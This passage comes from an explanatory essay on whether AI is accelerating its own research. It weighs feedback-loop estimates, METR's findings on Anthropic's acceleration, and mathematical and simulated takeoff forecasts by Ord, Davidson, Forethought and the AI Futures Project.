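Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor, r, to 1 because software efficiency and research input both seem to have tripled each year. They estimate the third factor at 6.5 from the relationship between models' ECI scores and their training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency raises a model's score as much as doubling compute. With that value, either doubling adds about 4.5 points.

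If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the amount of research, which requires each point to increase research by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that gain, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff thought AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop about 0.56, a little over half of what it would need.

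Even 9% is probably too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their work is only one input to research, alongside computing power for experiments. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, the gain falls to about 5% per point and the strength of the loop to 0.31.

The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of software progress differ so much. The table uses several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and keeps the growth of research input at threefold a year. Only the 15% figure is their own result.

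| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Returns to research | Gain per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But research input may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in research input would mean lower returns to research, which would raise the threshold again.

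Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. The 9% is an average over a period in which models went from barely useful to doing much of the coding. The latest points have probably added more than the first ones did, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

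### Narrow and broad capabilities

For the loop to work, AI only has to get better at AI research, which could happen without similar progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. If narrow capabilities accelerate, AI might progress rapidly in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and much less in work that depends on judgement or scarce data.

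AI may also speed up only some parts of AI research. Suppose training a model has two steps that each take half of the computing power, and AI finds better algorithms for only one of them. Even if that step needed no computing power at all, training would still take half as much as before. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

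Money can keep AI progress accelerating even when better software alone can't. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to build an even better one. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in their model of AI progress but expect them to be slower. These loops also make the record of past progress harder to interpret, because an acceleration that depends on buying more chips would end if the supply of chips stopped growing.

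### The sceptics

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the formula above, that would put its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 0.56. AI would then have made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, whereas the staff survey suggests four times. These conversions use Cunningham and colleagues' figures, not Naam's model, but they suggest that much of the disagreement is about how much AI helps researchers.

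Naam's evidence on that point comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need and recorded how often its models completed them with and without human help. Even on tasks of under 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they completed 80% of tasks of about 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the seven-month average and so showed little sign of improvement.

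Based on the ECI scores of OpenAI's models, Naam would have expected an 80% time horizon of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times what OpenAI recorded, and about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. He acknowledges that the tasks differ. A model can also be useful even if it needs help. If a researcher spends five minutes correcting an agent that has done four hours of work, the task doesn't count as a success on OpenAI's strictest measure, but the researcher has saved most of an afternoon.

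Anthropic's R&D Automation Index counts such assisted work and shows much faster change. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Naam points out that AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but completed none of it autonomously.

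The two companies' results can both be right, because AI can take on more of the work while still needing help just as often. Neither measure shows how much faster research has become. A project led by Claude could take as long as one led by a person, or produce less.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose argument Smith summarises on Noahpinion, agree that AI progress has accelerated, but they show that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also fit an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

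Rising costs are weaker evidence than they may seem. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, ten times the training compute adds about 15 ECI points, so each point takes about 17% more compute than the one before, even if nobody has any new ideas. We should therefore expect the cost per point to rise on a scale like ECI. Ideas can also get harder to find without stopping an explosion, as long as the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Garicano and Imas's argument therefore depends on the size of the effect in their model as well as its direction.

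### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up its own progress. METR investigated from 12 August to 29 October and could see figures on how Anthropic trained its models, how much computing power the training took and how unreleased models scored on benchmarks. It also interviewed about 15 key staff, according to the long extracts Zvi reproduces.

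METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

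Including unreleased models changes this estimate considerably. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had put in its documentation for Haiku 5.5 because METR includes newer models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi notes that with public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

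Anthropic's acceleration is consistent with the steady rise of the public ECI, which follows the best model from any company. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while by catching up. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which amounts to a smaller share of total progress. For example, if the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, or 40% of current progress. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2.

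METR reached the 80% figure partly by ruling out other explanations. It is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. This reasoning could fail if it overlooks another cause, and METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025.

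Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic cut parts of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

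### Can AI's help to researchers explain a doubling?

METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and the importance of computing power, according to the German version of its report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Cunningham and colleagues' figures show why. If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, it adds roughly 10 ECI points, and a threefold improvement in software adds another 7. The total of 17 is close to the observed rate. To double that rate without faster growth in compute, software would have to add 24 points a year, which would require its efficiency to improve about 40-fold a year instead of threefold.

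According to The Decoder, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before the introduction of coding agents, but the company considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated what the increase would imply for researchers' overall productivity if the new code were as good as the old. If researchers had spent half their time coding, their productivity would have risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other standard assumptions gave factors between 2.3 and 2.9. The true gain could be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose.

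Surveys suggest larger gains. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. In informal polls in October, users of the best internal model estimated an average gain of about 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

The next table converts these figures into overall progress. It uses Greenblatt's formula for the effect of labour on software and the split between compute and software given above, and assumes computing power keeps growing at its earlier rate. The last two columns are rough calculations, not published estimates.

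| Evidence | Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much code | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| Staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.2 times |

Only the October polls report gains large enough to explain a doubling, and Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence. Staff answered them with little effort, and a gain for one employee need not speed up the whole company. Earlier surveys had problems too. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative, and recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

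METR may have seen better evidence in the material Anthropic removed. AI might also help in ways the calculation leaves out, for example by generating training data. Or Anthropic's index may overstate the acceleration. It mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where training with rewards works best, so it could rise quickly without equal progress on less well-defined work. Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities would apply here. METR mentions this limitation but also notes that the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

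Even if METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, the acceleration may not sustain itself. Anthropic's computing power was still growing, and a year at a higher pace could reflect either a single jump in pace or the start of a continuing rise. Some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently risen further, which would fit the latter, but the public evidence covers too short a period to tell.

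### Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the speedup is plausibly due to automation of AI research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

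In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had not reached this threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later judged that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, concluded from the November findings that Anthropic had already reached the threshold.

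*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes Anthropic's next two documents, which appear to contradict each other. On 9 November the company wrote, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold itself, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the company can count expected progress toward the threshold. The announcement to investors is therefore partly a forecast, and it doesn't independently confirm METR's estimate.

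A twofold acceleration also need not be self-sustaining. A company could pass Anthropic's test with a feedback loop of strength 0.56, because AI can make research much faster even when each improvement leads to a smaller one.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on Noahpinion, expects AI to make the same leap in AI research that it recently made in mathematics. Wherever people can check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, he writes, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research also meets these conditions and, like mathematics, rewards persistence and combining ideas from different fields.

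Patel also estimates that an automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, because AI already works about ten times as fast as people and doesn't need nights or weekends off. Automated engineers could build tens of thousands of times more of the practice environments that developers use to train models.

The analogy is strongest for research whose results can be scored, such as making a training run cheaper or a program faster. It is weaker where testing an idea means training a large model, which takes far longer than the seconds a computer needs to verify a formal proof. Fifty times as much labour also wouldn't produce 50 times as much progress. Greenblatt's formula gives 8.6 times as much if computing power for research stays the same.

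Patel's argument is mainly about what will happen once AI matches the best human researchers, so it offers little evidence about the present. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI had not reached that level on open-ended questions by mid-2026. McCandlish likewise reads METR's report as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### The missing data

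Cunningham and colleagues mainly ask AI companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders have almost no data on how much computing power the companies use to run AI researchers, which determines how many can work at once.

Randomised experiments like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed would be even more informative, but expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest cheaper versions, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

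Changes in Anthropic's practices will complicate the next measurements. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next base model from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can verify either the delay or the waiting period. If Anthropic's progress slows in early 2027, the delay could be the reason, even if the feedback loop is as strong as before.

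The waiting period could still provide useful data if Anthropic measured the speed of its research before and after each new model became available. Researchers would have the previous model while they waited, so the comparison would measure the benefit of one step in capability, which Cunningham and colleagues could only guess at. But two weeks is a short time to measure research progress, and staff might postpone some work until the better model was available.

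## How the assumptions turn into takeoff forecasts

A takeoff forecast needs a starting speed, an end point and a rule for how the speed changes. Small differences in that rule can change the forecast from months to decades.

### Slowing, steady and accelerating growth

Most forecasts start from the growth equation for AI that does its own research, where A is software efficiency and p is the growth exponent:

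dA/dt = constant × A^p

If p is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last (at p = 0.5, A grows as the square of time). If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time, so A rises without limit as a particular date approaches. Mathematicians call this vertical asymptote a singularity.

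When nobody duplicates anyone else's work (λ = 1), p equals 2 − 1/r, where r is the returns to research. The next table is calculated from this rule and is not a published forecast. In the table, T is the time the first doubling takes.

| Returns to research r | Growth exponent p | Tenth doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Infinitely many take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 4.8T | 25T | forever |
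| 1 | 1 | T | 10T | forever |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.35T | 6.3T | 9.2T |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.04T | 3.3T | 3.4T |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first took three months, all ten would take about six years at r = 0.8 but ten months at r = 2. Three of the six published estimates of r have ranges that include every value of r in the table.

The value of r matters more the further away the end point is. Ten doublings take about 7 times as long at r = 0.8 as at r = 2, and twenty take 48 times as long. Halving T, which sets the starting speed, halves the total time at any distance.

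### Progress in steps

The equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord points out that real feedback loops run in steps, because developers have to build a better system before it can help with the next one. He calls the time one trip around the loop takes the *generation time*. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. These steps are so short that a continuous equation describes the howl well enough, but a step in AI research can take months.

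If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date. A then stays finite, however large each improvement is. Ord proves that A becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many steps.
- The gains in A add up without limit.

If the first condition fails, the loop completes only finitely many steps by any date. If the second fails, A never rises above some finite level. If both hold, the loop completes infinitely many steps before some date, and A passes every finite level by then.

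Ord illustrates the first condition with a model that Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AIs that do research take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or four years, at which point the model gives infinite speed.

Moravec later found that the computers don't have to double in speed each time. The generation time only has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If successive generations are 1, 4, 9 and 16 times as fast as the first, and the first step takes two years, the infinite series takes about 3.3 years. If they are only 1, 2, 3 and 4 times as fast, the steps still get shorter, but their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote.

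Without that, growth can still be far faster than exponential. Suppose every step takes six months. The first doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16, and each later multiplier is the square of the one before. After two and a half years, A has grown about two-billion-fold and is doubling every 11 days, but it never becomes infinite.

The continuous equation can't produce this pattern, because any p above 1 leads to an asymptote. Other continuous equations can, such as one in which A grows in proportion to A × log A, but only a narrow range of them falls between exponential growth and a singularity. In a model with steps, the pattern appears whenever the improvements grow quickly enough and the generation time can't shrink to zero. Ord therefore considers this pattern the default form of faster-than-exponential growth.

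If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next, many economic models would imply an approaching singularity, but Ord notes that the same pattern could continue indefinitely without one. He also warns that growth without a singularity could still be dangerous, since research that simply ran ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year.

A minimum generation time would eventually end the acceleration. Suppose no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes three months. Computers then become 16 times as fast each year until something else limits them. Ord expects an intelligence explosion to follow a similar course, with steady growth at human speed, then acceleration, then steady growth at machine speed and finally a plateau.

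How long each improvement loop takes depends on what the AI is improving. It may take seconds to rewrite the instructions and tools around a model, months to improve its training, and decades to replace the machines that make chips. Ord doubts that the shortest loops could cause runaway improvement on their own, because they leave most of the system unchanged.

### The delay from retraining

Many improvements to AI software only take effect once developers have trained a new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow such an explosion. At the time, training a leading model took about three months.

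The note's central guess is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before its pace of improvement doubles. With retraining, the pace doubles only if the training run also becomes twice as fast. Developers can achieve this by doubling training efficiency once more and using the gain to finish sooner rather than to make a smarter model. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, which is like lowering r from 1.25 to 1.2 in the table above. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

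Forethought found larger delays when it simulated an explosion that begins suddenly, with software already improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table shows how long the simulated software took to become infinitely efficient.

| Doublings of software before its pace doubles | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
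| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Part of the delay arises because half of the computers train models instead of doing research. The rest depends on how suddenly AI takes over the research. If automation is gradual, developers will shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so retraining will add less delay by the time AI does all the research. If automation is sudden, the first training runs will still take months.

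Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs still take about three months when it begins. Improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a finished model, could speed it up. Ord's doubts about short loops apply to these improvements.

The simulations reach infinity only because training time shrinks to zero, but Ord expects it to reach a minimum first. Company policy could also lengthen the loop. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research would limit the company to 26 generations a year, which is still far more than any company has produced.

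### Different starting lines

Bostrom offered a simple framework for takeoff speed in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and *recalcitrance* is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first, people supply most of the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, optimization power rises with the system's intelligence. If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential, and if it rises, growth is slower.

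The outcome therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes around and above the human level. Bostrom gave reasons why it might be low there, for example that a system able to read well could quickly absorb everything people have written. He did not derive a number of years from the formula.

Later forecasts do include numbers, but for different intervals. Davidson published one in 2023 through the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and another with Houlden in 2025. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a third in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

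| Forecast | Takeoff starts when | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI reaches human level | Time to superintelligence | No calculated figure |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Time until it could automate 100% | Median of about 3 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI can do all AI research | Years of normal progress achieved within one year | About a 60% chance of more than 3 |
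| AI Futures Project | AI can do all of a company's coding | Time to superintelligence | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 |

A slow result in one row can be compatible with a fast result in another. For example, Davidson's three years end roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson guessed that going from there to superintelligence would take less than a year, because human-level AI would speed up software research more than tenfold and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

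### Distance and speed

In his 2023 report, Davidson divided takeoff into a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more *effective compute* it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

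He estimated that human effort alone would increase the effective compute of the largest training run about threefold a year, or 10,000-fold in eight years. A more detailed model with extra bottlenecks lengthened this to 12 years. When he let AI automate part of the research and the wider economy, the time fell to about five years.

The median of three years came from running the model many times with different inputs. It was lower than the five years from his best guesses partly because some inputs can't occur together. If human-level AI is easy to train, for example, it can't be 100 million times harder to train than a system that already exists. Ruling out such combinations shortened the typical distance. In some runs AI research was also easier to automate than other work, which shortened takeoff further.

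The result depends most on how hard human-level AI is to train. If it is easy, the distance is short, and a company's largest training run will probably still use only a small share of the world's chips. The company could then cross much of the distance by buying more chips or reassigning those it has. Many of the model's takeoffs of under a year happen this way, so they depend on spending as well as on AI that improves AI.

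The model also leaves out delays between building a system and using it, and assumes plentiful data. According to AI Futures Project, computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson assumed. Updating those inputs moves the model's date for human-level AI from around 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### How far software can go

Davidson and Houlden start later, when AI can already do all AI research, and hold computing power fixed. They therefore needed estimates of how much research speeds up when AI takes over, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They put the chance of more than three years of progress in one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%. They measure a year of progress by the recent combined gains from computing power and software, but in their simulations all the gains have to come from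 software.

This rough calculation assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency threefold. Three years of combined progress is then worth about 11 doublings of efficiency, and ten years about 38. The table shows how many times faster than today software would have to be improving at the start to fit either amount of progress into one year, assuming that λ is 1 and software can improve without limit.

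| Returns to research r | Initial speed-up needed for 3 years' progress in one | Initial speed-up needed for 10 years' progress in one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 times | about 2,200 times |
| 1 | 7 times | 24 times |
| 1.2 | 4.2 times | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |

If r is 0.8, making even three years of progress in one year takes a very large initial speed-up. If r is 1.2 or more, an explosion that makes three years of progress in a year needs only a little more speed to make ten. Whether it reaches ten depends mainly on how soon software approaches its limits and r falls.

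That distance is also the least certain input. In an online discussion of *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a commenter who appears to be one of its authors says the estimate was based on interviews about how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. The commenter calls the estimate especially speculative and accepts that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

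### Research taste

The AI Futures Project emphasizes *research taste* in its model, meaning the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers in taste, then improves until it is superintelligent. Once coding is automated, experiments become the main bottleneck, and better taste makes each one more valuable.

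Whether taste alone could sustain an acceleration depends on three estimates:

- how much more the best researchers gain from each experiment than median ones
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly ideas get harder to find

The second estimate is based on how fast AI has crossed the human range on a variety of measures, so the problems with that record also affect the estimate. The project also uses the human range to define superintelligence. An AI is superintelligent when, on virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. A wider human range therefore puts superintelligence further away.

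In the project's earlier model, made for *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, with median inputs, each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only taste improves. Ten doublings would take 3.2 times as long as the first in the old model and 26 times as long in the new one. These results roughly match the rows for r = 2 and r = 0.8 in the first table, although the project counts doublings of research speed rather than software efficiency.

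A slowing loop doesn't necessarily prevent superintelligence in this model, because the company keeps adding computers. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, puts the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of full coding automation at 60%, up from 43% in his version of the model, mainly because AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. The two hardware loops are slower, but they could keep progress going after the software loop had stalled.

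AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the latest version, which simulates the training of each leading AI model. The earlier version applied better algorithms without waiting for a new model. The change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. New evidence also led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly research taste improves, which makes the forecast takeoff faster. His colleague Brendan Halstead suspects that the simulation still leaves out some steps that must happen one after another, so he sets a minimum of six months on takeoff in a quarter of his simulations.

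The update also changes how the project estimates when takeoff will begin. In a simplified version, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, assumes that AI currently makes coders twice as fast, that the gain beyond their normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. At that rate, the gain takes about 21 months to rise from 1 to 19, which puts full coding automation in spring 2028. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

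These forecasts now assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. A government limit or a voluntary pause could therefore delay takeoff without showing that the model was wrong.

The choice of model may matter more than any single input. The *AI 2027* timelines model did not properly account for diminishing returns to software research, and later versions treated retraining as instantaneous until the 2026 update. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular input values. Ord gives a mathematical reason to agree. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole course of the feedback loop, so measurements over a limited period can't settle it without strong assumptions about the rest.

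### Why a median hides the fast cases

When r is close to 1, even modest uncertainty about it produces a wide and lopsided range of takeoff times. Suppose the first doubling takes a month, λ is 1, and the five values of r below are equally likely. The times again come from simple arithmetic.

| r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 14 years |
| 0.8 | 2 years |
| 1 | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 6 months |
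| 1.67 | 4 months |

The median is 10 months and the average is about 3.6 years, but neither describes the range well. The slow case is 17 times as long as the median, while the fastest is more than a third of the median. Times can stretch almost without limit, but they can't fall below zero, or below the minimum generation time if there is one.

The results of Davidson's 2023 simulations have a similar shape. Half of the takeoffs took less than 2.9 years, but a tenth took less than 10 months and another tenth took more than 12.5 years. Someone who prepared only for a three-year takeoff would be badly wrong in either case.

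The AI Futures Project's median results leave out a substantial chance of a much faster takeoff. With median inputs, taste alone makes each doubling slower than the last, but doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* model. With Lifland's inputs, the median time from full coding automation to superintelligence is more than three years, but about one simulation in four takes less than one year.

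The fast cases also tend to come early. Among simulations in which AI surpasses human coders in 2027, 35% speed up more than the *AI 2027* model did, about twice the share among all simulations. Some inputs make AI more useful to researchers both before and after it automates coding, so they make takeoff both earlier and shorter. Kokotajlo is not sure the correlation is real, because if full automation comes late, companies will have far more computers by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

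### Continuous but fast

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for what he called a slow takeoff, in which world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, several times the current rate of world growth. On Bostrom's scale, which runs from minutes to centuries, such a takeoff could easily count as moderate.

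A path can meet Christiano's condition and still accelerate sharply. Suppose output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months. If the pattern continued, all the doublings after the first would fit into the next four years. This path has no jumps, and each stage gives some warning of the next. In a discontinuous takeoff, by contrast, output might grow by 3% a year until a new AI system arrived and then double within months.

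Christiano expects continuous progress because people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the version that has a huge impact. If AI that can do all research is very valuable, AI that can do most of it is too, and many companies will compete to build it. A sudden jump would mean that the developers of earlier systems had missed something extremely valuable.

A jump is most likely if AI, like the first atomic bomb, does little until the last part is in place. Bostrom suggested that if researchers took a long time to find a single key insight, everything else might be ready by then, and AI could go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

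None of the numerical forecasts above represents such a jump directly. Davidson's 2023 model assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort. It gave a 10% chance that takeoff would take less than 0.8 years, which Davidson lowered to 0.3 years by judgement, partly to allow for jumps. It also gave a 10% chance that takeoff would take more than 12.5 years, which he raised to 20 years because real companies need time to train and deploy their systems.

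A continuous takeoff could also look like a jump to everyone outside the company where it happens. Suppose an AI company releases one model a year, and its internal research starts making three years of normal progress in one. Its staff would see steady improvement from week to week, but the public would see a new model three years ahead of the last one. World output might barely have changed by then, because other businesses would have had no time to use the new system, so Christiano's economic warning signs would come too late.
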